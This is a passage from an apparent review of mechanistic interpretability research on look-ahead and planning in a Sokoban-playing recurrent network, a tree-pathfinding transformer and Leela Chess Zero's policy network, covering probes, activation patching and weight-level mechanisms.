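In one of the highest-scoring results in the Sokoban research, a linear probe on a whole layer accounted for 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the network's value estimate. Correlation probably explains this score. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe may be counting the squares that the agent will step on, which nearly determines the remaining reward. The score is therefore poor evidence that the network assigns values to alternative plans.

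The DRC(9,1) shows that the layer where a plan is easiest to read may not be the layer where changing it most affects behaviour. The box probe was slightly more accurate in the eighth layer than in the sixth, but interventions on box routes worked far better in the sixth. Bush and colleagues suggest that the later layers carry a copy of a plan that the network can change only in earlier layers.

Probes on language models have also found information that the model does not appear to use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers gave a model the first sentence of a story and trained a probe to predict which animal the model would name in the second. They then intervened on the features the probe had found, which appeared to lack the causal effect that planning requires. They concluded that the model was probably not planning the animal in advance.

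Text can also be predictable without any planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore includes a negative control that uses probes to predict later words in ordinary text and compares them with a baseline based only on word frequency. A similar control in Sokoban would test the probe on another competent player's moves on the same levels. If it predicted those moves as well as the agent's own, its accuracy would come more from information about the level than from the agent's plan.

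Models with similar probe scores can also behave very differently. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), linear probes recovered the state of a simulated pushing task from four trained models, with scores that differed by less than 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The success rates of systems that planned with these models ranged from 49% to 93%.

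## Reading the planning algorithm from the weights

Probes and interventions show that the Sokoban network holds a plan and acts on it, but they don't show how it computes the plan. The weights can help explain this. They are the same on every board, so a mechanism found in them should also operate in levels that nobody has examined. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of the computation through the weights of the 1.29-million-parameter copy. The final version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

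In outline, the network marks short pieces of path at the boxes and targets and lengthens them one square at a time. Pieces that run into walls lose their activation, and where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The network represents a path only as a series of neighbouring squares, each marked with the direction that leads to the next, so no single place in the network holds the whole path.

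### Labelling the channels

The hidden state has 32 channels in each of three layers, 96 in total. Taufeeque and colleagues viewed every channel as a map of the board while the network played, guessed what it marked, and tested the guess. They write L1H17 for channel 17 of the hidden state in layer 1, counting from 0, so L1 is the middle layer. This channel marks the squares from which the agent will push a box down.

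| Group | What the channels mark | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next move, repeated on every square | 4 |
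| Entity | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined path channels make up the 59 path channels. The other 37 include the 21 that nobody has explained.

A network can spread one concept over many channels, so single channels might not have had readable meanings. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues had used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts spread this way. Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Every interpretable feature they found already had its own channel. For the agent's next move, the channels' F1 scores averaged 5.9 points higher than the autoencoder features'.

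Reading the maps still takes some care because many are shifted about a square from the board they describe, and many channels mark a move with a negative value instead of a positive one. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's shift by trying every shift of up to two squares and keeping the best fit.

They checked the labels with a linear regression that predicts each channel's activations from 17 features of a square. Five describe the present board (the agent, floor, empty targets, and boxes on and off targets) and 12 describe future moves. The predictions correlated with the real activations at 66.4% for box-movement channels, 50.8% for agent-movement channels and 48.0% for combined path channels. Channels without a label reached 40.2%, so this check barely distinguishes combined path channels from unlabeled ones. When the regression left out future moves, the correlation reportedly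 fell below 20% for every channel. That supports the path labels, though it is hard to see how the correlation could fall that far for channels that mark targets, because the remaining features still included the targets.

The labels in the informal notes on each channel also vary in quality. Some are clear, such as the one linking L0H13 to upward box moves, but the note for L0H0 reads "some box-left-moves?". In L1H9, which mostly marks future positions, the values along the outer wall rise steadily through the episode, as if they tracked time.

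### The equations for one tick

At every tick, each layer computes four arrays. All four have the same form, with different weights:

W_e \* e + W_1 \* h_below + W_2 \* h_own + b

Here \* is convolution, e is the encoded board, h_below is the hidden state of the layer below (or, for the bottom layer, of the top one), h_own is the layer's own hidden state from the previous tick, and b is a constant. The layer then applies a squashing function to each array:

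- new content i and output gate o use tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1;
- input gate j and forget gate f use the sigmoid function, which gives values between 0 and 1.

These combine as in the ConvLSTM update given earlier. In one line, with c_old for the old cell state,

h_new = o × tanh(f × c_old + i × j).

The output gate of a standard LSTM lies between 0 and 1. This network uses tanh instead, so the gate can turn an activation negative, and negative activations allow the network to abandon a path.

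Taufeeque and colleagues simplified these equations after replacing each part with its average at the first tick of every game step. Averaging the forget gate lowered performance by 2.7%, and averaging the cell state c lowered it by 21.3%. Averaging i, j, o or the hidden state h left the network unable to solve a single level. They therefore treat the old cell state's contribution as a constant μ, which gives

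h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j).

In this approximation, all information about the plan passes through the hidden state and the kernels W_1 and W_2. The approximation leaves out the cell state, but a loss of 21% is large for an omitted component, so the cell state must matter in a fair number of levels.

The encoder has its own complication. It turns the three colour values of each square into 32 numbers, and those numbers have no fixed meaning, because the next layer could undo any mixing of them. But the encoder consists of two convolutions with no squashing function between or after them, so the whole chain up to a gate is linear. For the output gate,

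W_oe \* (W_E2 \* (W_E1 \* x + b_1) + b_2) = (W_oe \* W_E2 \* W_E1) \* x + constant.

The three kernels on the right merge into one. Two kernels of widths a and b combine into one of width a + b − 1, so the encoder's two 4×4 kernels make a 7×7 kernel, and combining that with the gate's 3×3 kernel makes a 9×9 kernel, which covers up to four squares in every direction. The merged kernel acts directly on the picture of the board, so an observer can easily see which colours it responds to, and where.

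### Starting and extending a path

The merged kernels start the plan. In a channel for rightward box moves, a box activates squares to its right, which it would cross, and a target activates squares to its left, where a box moving right must come from. The first pieces of path therefore appear at both ends at once, within the range of a single 9×9 kernel. Some channels start the path at only one end. L0H17, another channel for rightward moves, starts pieces at the boxes and the agent but not at the targets.

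The pieces then grow through *plan extension kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues' name for the 3×3 kernels that connect path channels to one another. A linear extension kernel copies activation in the "right" channel one square further right, or one square further left when the path is growing backwards from a target. A turn extension kernel passes activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "right" to "down", so that a path can turn a corner.

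The linear kernels have larger weights than the turn kernels, so a path usually turns only where the straight continuation has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a straight extension passes on 0.8 of the activation and a turn passes on 0.3. After five extensions, a straight path has 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 of its starting activation, while a path with one turn has 0.8⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.12.

These kernels encode part of a transition model, a planner's rule for how each action changes the position. For example, pushing a box right moves it one square to the right, and the weights encode this as a shift of one square to the right. Each layer has its own path channels and can move information one square, so a path could in principle grow three squares per tick. In the corridors that Bush and colleagues built, plans grew by slightly more than one square per tick.

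The network also needs a way to stop extending a path. When Taufeeque and colleagues applied the extension kernels to a finished rightward path, the activation spread onto the box's square at one end and the target's square at the other. In the working network, the encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values at those squares, which cancel the spread. Walls produce negative values in the same way.

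The same arrangement keeps the plan up to date as the agent carries it out. When a new picture of the board arrives, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and boxes and adds values there with the opposite sign to the plan's. This removes from the plan the move the agent has just made. Without it, old arrows would stay on squares that the agent and boxes had already passed.

### Two equally good paths

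Growth from both ends can produce more than one complete path. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. They tracked the sum of channels L1H17 (down) and L1H13 (right).

| Tick, counted from the start | What the channels contain |
|---|---|
| 2nd | Parts of both paths, mostly from the encoder. Down and right are about equally strong at the box's square |
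| 2nd to 8th | Linear kernels lengthen the segments, turn kernels join them at the corners, and negative values stop them at the target and at obstacles |
| 6th | Down wins at the box's square |
| After that | The right-then-down path fades |

The competition comes from the kernels that connect short-term path channels at the same square. On average, each direction's channels strengthen themselves and weaken the channels for the other three directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

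An invented example shows why a slight advantage is enough for one direction to win. Suppose that at each tick a direction's new activation is 1.5 times its old one minus 0.5 times its rival's. If down starts at 0.50 and right at 0.46, down rises to 0.52, 0.56, 0.64 and 0.80 over the next four ticks, while right falls to 0.44, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.16, and then below zero on the fifth. The sum stays at 0.96, and the difference doubles at each tick. The real network also applies squashing functions, so the winning activation levels off instead of growing forever.

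If down and right start equal, the rule in this example leaves them tied, but the network's weights break the tie because down strengthens itself slightly more than right does. This preference for down is a quirk of the training run and doesn't depend on the level.

To test the mechanism, the researchers set the kernels between the down and right channels to zero. The network could then no longer suppress the right-then-down plan, and both paths stayed active. This is good evidence that these weights determine which plan the network chooses, although it comes from one level designed to have a tie.

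When one path is shorter, the network usually picks it, but apparently without measuring length. The shorter path's two ends meet sooner, and the winning direction then suppresses any path the network is still extending. Taufeeque and colleagues separated length from timing by writing two unfinished paths of different lengths, each two squares short of the target, into the starting hidden state of a level. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger at the target because it arrived in a straight line. The researchers compare the strength of these activations to a value function because it determines which path the network keeps.

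### Backing out of a dead end

The choice that wins at a square can still lead to a dead end, so the network needs a way to undo it. The extension kernels also do this, because they multiply whatever activation they receive and so spread negative values along a path in the same way as positive ones.

Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this on a 20-by-20-square level with three marked points, D1, D2 and D3. As usual, paths start at both the box and the target. The path of interest grows backwards from the target.

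1. At D1 the path can continue straight up, through a channel for downward box moves, or turn left, through a channel for rightward ones. (The directions are reversed because the path is growing from its end.) The straight continuation is stronger and wins.
2. At D2 a wall blocks the way up. The path turns into L2H9, a long-term channel for rightward box moves, and continues until it meets another wall at D3. It has reached D3 by the 17th tick.
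3. At the wall, the output gate of L2H9 is strongly negative, and it turns the activation there negative.
4. The negative value travels back from D3 towards D2. It travels through the forward extension kernel, since the path itself had grown backwards.
5. The downward path weakens as far back as D1. The alternative there is no longer suppressed, so a path grows along it and meets the one coming from the box.

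According to the conference slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, the completed path is visible at the 29th tick, 12 ticks after the dead end. Those 12 ticks equal four game steps' worth of computation and are an example of how the network uses extra time.

The researchers then repeated the run but replaced the negative values on the wall squares near D3 with positive ones of the same size. This time the network drew its path straight through the wall instead of backing out, and it never found the correct route.

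Taufeeque and colleagues also ran a broader test on 512 levels. They looked for moments when a marked square lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. When they flipped the neighbour's sign, the marked square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the short-term channels, such as competition between directions and avoiding deadlocks.

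Flipping the sign is an imprecise test because it adds a positive push as well as removing the negative one. The positive push might have kept the marked square active even if the negative neighbour had not caused the original drop. Setting the neighbour to zero would remove only the negative push. The walled-off level is more convincing because a path through a wall is a specific mistake that the hypothesis predicts.

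### Two boxes that cross the same square

Winner-takes-all causes a problem when two boxes must leave the same square in different directions. If the first box has to go right and the second must later go down, the plan needs both moves, but the channel for right would suppress the channel for down at that square, and the network would lose the second box's route.

The network avoids this with two kinds of channel. Short-term channels predict moves within about the next ten steps and compete with one another, while long-term channels hold later moves and don't compete. Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC to measure how well each kind predicts moves. AUC is the probability that a channel is more active on a square where the move will happen than on one where it won't. Short-term box channels score above 95% for the next ten steps. Long-term channels approach 95% for later moves, and together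 the two kinds cover moves up to 50 steps ahead.

The researchers traced how a move passes from long-term to short-term channels. They averaged over many squares where one box moved right at time 0 and another moved down later. Before time 0, the long-term channel L0H14 already marks "down" and feeds the output gate (o) of L1H17, the short-term channel for down. Meanwhile L0H9, a short-term channel for right, drives L1H17's input gate (j) towards zero. In the simplified equation, h ≈ o × tanh(μ + i × j), so when j is close to zero, the new content i has almost no effect on h, however strong it is. Once the first box has moved, the encoder erases the rightward move, L0H9's activation falls, j rises and L1H17 starts to mark "down".

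In three of the four directions, the long-term activation falls after the first move, as one would expect if the short-term channel takes over, but it does not fall for upward moves.

### From the plan to the next move

The network also has to turn its map of box pushes into moves for the agent. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it and move down too. L1H18, an agent-movement channel, contains a copy of the downward box moves in L1H17, shifted up one square. The agent-movement channels also have extension kernels, which find a route from the agent to the box and stop at both ends. The result is a map of all the agent's future moves, from which the network still has to pick the first.

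It does this over the three ticks of a game step:

1. At the first tick, a pattern in L2H27 marks the agent's square, and all four grid-next-action channels receive a positive contribution there.
2. The agent-movement channel for each direction lowers the grid-next-action channels for the other three. By the second tick, only the channel for the planned direction is strongly active at the agent's square. The cell state accumulates this activation, and it is the one place where the forget gate turned out to be important.
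3. The network takes the maximum of each grid-next-action channel over the board and copies it to every square of the matching pooled-next-action channel. At the third tick, the output stage reads the move from there.

L2H27 is the pooled channel for "left", so it marks the agent's position at the start of a game step and a possible move at the end. A channel's label may therefore apply only at some ticks.

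### Testing the description

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the labels on 10,000 moves. They changed a group of channels according to its label and checked whether the agent's move changed as intended.

| Channels changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action | 99.7% |
| Grid next action | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |

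The two highest scores confirm where the chosen move is encoded, but they reveal little about planning because the pooled channels feed directly into the output stage. The important result is the 86.3% for box movement, though it is only four points above the earlier probes' best-case score. Both scores count an edit as a success if any one of the alternative moves works. The agent-movement score is lower partly because the test again included moves where the agent was pushing a box.

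The earlier memory-clearing experiment also supports the grouping, since clearing the path channels lowered the solve rate far more than clearing the other 37. But that experiment measures how much the network relies on a channel's memory, which is different from how much it needs the channel. Removing the entity channel L1H10, which mainly marks targets and boxes, changed the agent's play in 18 of 20 levels. Clearing the memory of such a channel does little harm because the targets appear again in the network's input at the next step.

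The structure also appears in other training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the main network. In all four, the averaged kernels extend paths forwards and backwards. Most of the four also showed the winner-takes-all pattern, in which a direction strengthens itself and weakens the rest. The channel counts may not be exact, because the main network's count includes three grid-next-action channels, while labelling by hand found four.

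Averaging can also make weights look more regular than they are. When the researchers plotted the extension kernels individually, many showed the ideal pattern but most did not. As a group, the kernels extend a path by one square per application, but a single kernel may also do something else, or contribute a part that makes sense only in combination with others.

Each of these tests examines one mechanism at a time. A stricter test would write the described algorithm as an ordinary program, with no trained weights, and count how often it chose the same moves as the network. The mismatches would show how much of the network's play the description leaves out.

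### Larger boards

A description of the weights should also predict how the network behaves on boards unlike those in training. The convolutional layers can run on a board of any size, but the output stage cannot, because it has a separate weight for every channel at every square.

In the earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's output stage, which has about 800,000 parameters, with a probe that has 135. The probe predicts the next move at each square of the last layer and combines the predictions using their average, their maximum and the share of squares that are positive. After being fitted on 3,000 levels to reproduce the original stage's output, it chose the same move as that stage 77.9% of the time on medium levels. The four channels that best indicated the next move in that study are the ones the later study identified as pooled next action, which explains why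 such a small probe can work.

With the new output stage and a limit of 1,000 steps, the network attempted collections of levels that people had designed.

| Board | Levels | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides at most 10 squares | 486 | 221 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 203 | 38 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 484 | 64 (13%) |

The largest boards it solved measured 14 by 27 and 18 by 21 squares, nearly four times the area of a training board. The network also failed more than half of the levels that would fit on a training board, so size only partly explains the falling solve rate. Results also depended heavily on the level collection. The network solved 87% of one collection made for children but none of the 50 levels in another called "Sokoban". Some failures are probably due to the new output stage, whose output often differs from the old one's.

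The zigzag corridors give a cleaner test of size. The network failed to solve those of 16 by 16 squares or larger, however much computation it used. In the larger corridors, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete path to the targets.

The extension mechanism could explain this. If each extension passes on less activation than it receives, a path fades with distance until it is too weak to extend. More ticks do not help, because they repeat the same weak step. In the earlier illustration, where 0.8 of the activation survives each square, 0.8¹⁵ = 3.5% would be left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.8 to 0.96, leaving 54%.

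Taufeeque and colleagues made this change by multiplying the kernels that carry hidden states forward by 1.2, without retraining. The network then solved zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. They also enlarged the level with the dead end to 40 by 40 squares. The original network failed there because its plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. With the stronger kernels, the plan extended much further. The agent was about halfway after 100 steps and went on to solve the level.

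According to the paper's main text, a factor of 1.4 solves the 40-by-40 level, but according to an appendix, 1.2 solves it and the network gets stuck at 1.4. In the simple model, a factor of 1.4 would turn 0.8 into 1.12, so activation would grow with distance until the squashing functions limited it. Walls might then no longer stop a path, which could explain why the network gets stuck.

This is some of the best evidence for the description, because it led to a specific change in the weights that fixed a specific failure. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because the scaled weights also include the connections through which directions compete, and stronger competition might have contributed to the improvement. These levels also consist of long routes built to stretch the plan. Measuring the solve rate on ordinary levels with the same scaling would show whether the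 longer reach hurts performance there.

### What remains unexplained

The most obvious gap is the 21 channels without a label. An appendix to *Interpreting learned search* describes them as not very useful, but the main text says they are sometimes important and seem to be used on harder levels. Taufeeque and colleagues are confident that these channels influence the agent only through the short-term path channels, because several of the short-term channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. This is weak evidence, since a channel can predict a move without being the only influence on it. The 29 combined path channels have a label, but it describes what they contain and not what the network uses them for.

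Several behaviours also remain unexplained. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, which saves a lot of work, but only when box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. What makes the paths grow in these directions is unknown. The plan also sometimes changes when an obstacle has a slightly different shape or the agent starts one square away, although neither change affects which plan is best.

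The description is weakest on how the network coordinates several boxes. The mechanisms in the weights find a route for each box separately, yet the agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second, and returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say how or when it decides to switch. Deadlock avoidance is another gap, because they mention heuristics that prevent deadlocks but do not trace them through the weights.

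Coordination occasionally fails. In one medium level that Taufeeque and colleagues found in their earlier study, the agent pushed a box onto a target, pushed it off to make room for a second box, and kept alternating between the two indefinitely. Both boxes had a good route to that target, and nothing in the network determined which box should go there.

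## Look-ahead in networks that cannot run longer

The Sokoban network and looped puzzle solvers can repeat the same layers, so a tester can give them more time. Many other networks run each layer once and then answer. They keep nothing from one pass to the next, so showing them the same position again produces the same output, and a tester cannot use thinking steps to find out whether they look ahead. Any look-ahead has to happen in a single pass, with each layer building on the results of the one before. In the residual network that plays Sokoban, for example, the plan forms over successive blocks.

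Networks that cannot run longer are a useful comparison because they can still look ahead. Researchers can follow their computation from layer to layer, much as Bush and colleagues followed the DRC's plan from tick to tick. They understand almost completely how one small transformer finds paths in trees. They know much less about how a far larger transformer plays chess, but its failures show that a network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move.

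### Chaining backward through a tree

A transformer divides its input into tokens and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. In every layer, *attention heads* copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to output the path from a tree's root to a goal node, one node at a time. Each input lists the links of a random tree with 16 nodes, then names the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. After training on 150,000 trees, the network gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

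The difficulty is in choosing between a node's two children, because the goal may be several levels further down. Going up the tree involves no choice, since every node has only one parent. The network therefore works backward from the goal:

1. In the first layer, attention copies each parent's name to the token of its child. It also copies the goal to the last token, where the network produces its next output.
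2. In the second layer, the attention head finds the link that leads to the goal and copies the parent from that link to the last token.
3. Each later layer does the same for the parent it has just received, which takes the network one level further up.

Suppose the path is R, A, C, G, where R is the root and G is the goal. The last token receives C in the second layer, A in the third and R in the fourth. R is the network's current position, so the next node to output is A. Six layers allow at most five such steps.

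Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping activations between trees. If the head in the fourth layer copies the node three links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share this node. These swaps preserved close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five links. This is stronger evidence than ablation would give, because ablation would show only that the head matters, not what its output represents.

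On longer paths, the network also uses tokens that carry no needed information, such as commas, for working memory. It climbs from several other nodes at once, stores the pieces of path in these tokens, and joins overlapping pieces at the last token. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the contents of these tokens with those from another tree, the output stayed the same for paths of up to four links, barely changed at five, and changed considerably beyond that. The last two layers also apply a heuristic that favours children with children of their own, because a leaf other than the goal is a dead end. The network therefore looks ahead reliably to a certain depth and relies partly on this heuristic beyond it. The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the links from the leaves up, although the network trained on shuffled lists.

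Later work found that a transformer's reach can grow much faster than one link per layer. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that learned to find the next step towards a goal in directed graphs, where a node can have several parents. These networks keep a set of reachable nodes for every node at once, and each layer merges these sets. If A leads to B within four steps and B leads to C within four, one merge shows that A leads to C within eight. In the ideal case, the reach doubles with each layer and grows from one link to 2⁵ = 32 in five layers, whereas climbing would add only five links.

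This method was hard to learn. Networks learned it only when trained on graphs where shortcuts failed. Larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help. A network trained on problems up to 12 steps deep could also solve those of 13 and 14 steps, but no deeper ones. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that when transformers write out a depth-first search, each added layer similarly doubles the distance they can check before every move. That construction is exact, but large trained models appear to search only approximately. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) instead studies a one-layer transformer that makes up for its lack of depth by writing out the path from the goal to the root and then reversing it.

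### Leela Chess Zero's policy network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network's policy output assigns a probability to every legal move, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to explore. The studies of look-ahead examine the network without the search. The network alone still plays far better than most amateurs.

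The version they examine is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 100 million parameters. It has one token for each of the 64 squares, and every token can exchange information with every other. The score of a move depends only on the final vectors at the piece's starting and landing squares. If the network represents later moves the same way, information about them should also be at their starting and landing squares.

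Unlike the Sokoban agent, Leela was trained to reproduce the result of a search in a single pass. For each training position, a tree search guided by an earlier network examined the possible moves, and the training target was the share of the search's visits that each move received. Look-ahead in Leela therefore cannot show that reward alone produces look-ahead. But the targets recorded only the shares for the immediate moves, not the continuations the search explored after them, so the network could in principle have learned to match the targets by recognizing patterns on the board.

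### Finding the squares of future moves

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for positions in which pattern recognition was unlikely to be enough. They started with about 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one winning move and a best line of play for both sides. They kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a network with only 390,000 parameters found difficult, and in which the opponent's reply was fairly obvious.

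Here, the first move is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a corrupted version with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that greatly lowered the probability Leela assigned to the winning move but hardly affected the small network's output. They ran Leela on the original position while replacing the activations of one square in one layer with those from the corrupted version. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigned to the winning move.

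In the early layers, patching the changed square had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands became important, and in the last few layers, the first move's landing square mattered most. At layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

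The shift between squares suggests that information moves from the third move's landing square to the first's. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that does this, called L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12). Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from another. One entry controls what the first landing square receives from the third. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, removing the one entry lowered the log odds by much less than 1.5, so L12H12 cannot be the only route.

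They also found heads whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head could, for example, compute what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they blocked the heads for the piece that makes the third move from carrying information out of that move's landing square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

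Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move's landing square from the activations. It is a *bilinear* probe, which means that it scores pairs of squares:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁),

where h₁ is the vector at the first move's landing square, h_y is the vector at a candidate square y, and U and V are learned matrices. An attention head computes its entries in much the same way. The probe picked the right square with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The random network is a good control for the architecture, and the Sokoban probes had none like it. A probe on the small trained network would be a stricter control, because it would show how much ordinary chess knowledge contributes without the ability to find these moves.

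The results were strongest for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. These made up 83% of the selected puzzles. On the rest, most of the effects were weaker, and removing the key entry of L12H12 mattered less than removing all its other entries. The experiments are good evidence that Leela uses information about a later move in such tactical positions, but they do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

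### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves of the best line, again counting both players' moves. The fifth move's landing square had a clear effect in many groups of puzzles, and L12H12 sometimes carried information from it too. The effect was strongest when the third and fourth moves landed on the same square, as they do when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The seventh move had a small effect, and the probe's accuracy in predicting it was only slightly higher than with a random network. The network's look-ahead is therefore much weaker over seven moves than over three, and seven is close to its limit.

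The same attention patterns appeared at different points in a line. For example, head L12H12 responded to a sacrifice on the third move much as it did to one on the first. This suggests a reusable mechanism instead of a separate rule for each distance. The network also seems to handle lines that end in checkmate differently. L12H12 mattered more in those lines, while head L12H17 mattered more in the others.

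To look for alternative lines, Cruz searched more than four million puzzles for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Of these, 609 puzzles met further conditions, such as different landing squares for the two lines. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability Leela gave to the first move of the other line.

The network therefore uses information about how both lines continue. It could still score each line separately, without comparing them, because the output stage turns all the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If patching lowers the score of one move, the other's probability rises automatically.

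Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found something similar in a newer Leela network. They approximated its attention and feed-forward parts with sparse features, like those of a sparse autoencoder, and traced which features influenced each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel.

Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might recognize "a knight sacrifice here, with a rook able to reach that square" as a single pattern, in which case the rook's square would also matter causally. The piece-movement heads make this less likely, since they seem to help compute what a piece would do after it moves. But nobody has explained Leela as completely as the tree transformer, where each head's role is described precisely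 enough to predict which activations are interchangeable.

### Reading a move after every layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what happens to the results of look-ahead in the rest of the network. They applied the logit lens after each layer to see which move the network would choose at that point.

The usual version of the lens does not work on Leela because of how it rescales its activations. Each attention or feed-forward part computes an update f(h) from the current vector h, and the network then forms

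new h = LayerNorm(α h + f(h)),

where α is a constant and LayerNorm rescales the vector. Skipping the later layers would also skip their rescaling, and the output stage would receive vectors of a kind it never saw in training. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set f(h) to zero in all later layers but kept the rescaling. Their method has no trained parameters. This matters because some other versions of the lens learn to reproduce the final output, which would hide the disagreements between layers that they wanted to find.

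They played the policies from different layers against one another to check that the intermediate readings were meaningful. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Layers are numbered 0 to 14.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input encoding, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
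| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Playing strength rises quickly at first, then slowly, and very quickly in the last few layers. The final layer adds almost 600 points, so the full network should score about 97% against the policy read out one layer earlier.

The network changes its ranking of moves as the layers proceed, rather than simply becoming more confident in one choice. Move rankings in the middle layers have almost no correlation with the final ranking, while the overall uncertainty stays about the same. In one puzzle, the correct move is a knight sacrifice that leads to checkmate. It ranked first after layer 6, at 27%, but a queen check that loses the queen ranked first after layers 9 and 10. The knight move was first again after layer 11, a rook move replaced it after layer 12, and the knight move was the final choice, at 88%.

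### Solutions that disappear

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call *forgotten puzzles*, the correct move loses its lead and never regains it. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct first move led after some intermediate layer but not at the output, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those take two moves by the player.

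With so many layers, the correct move might sometimes rank first by luck. But in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, it still ranked first after the attention part of the last layer, and the last feed-forward network, the final step before the output stage, moved it out of first place.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether failed look-ahead explained the forgetting. Patching produced the same shift from the third move's landing square to the first's, and removing the key entry of L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

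These results show that look-ahead is present, but not that it produced the correct move in each intermediate layer. A more direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move led after layer 13. The correct move lost its lead in 29.9% of them when the one entry in L12H12 was removed, and in 9.8% when all the head's other entries were removed instead. Removing the one entry together with the matching entry in a second head increased the share to 44.4%. The intermediate solution therefore depended on look-ahead in a substantial share of these puzzles. The true share could be higher, because information can also travel by other routes.

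"Solved internally" is too strong a description for at least some of the forgotten puzzles, even though the policy had ranked the right move first. The same transformer also feeds a value output, which gave the player an average win probability of only 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones. Once the correct move was on the board, the estimate for the forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues point out that the low estimate is consistent with the moves the policy prefers. But the value output learned from games in which a tree search chose the moves, and such a search almost always finds these solutions. A network that had fully worked out the win should therefore give a higher estimate.

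### A preference for safe moves

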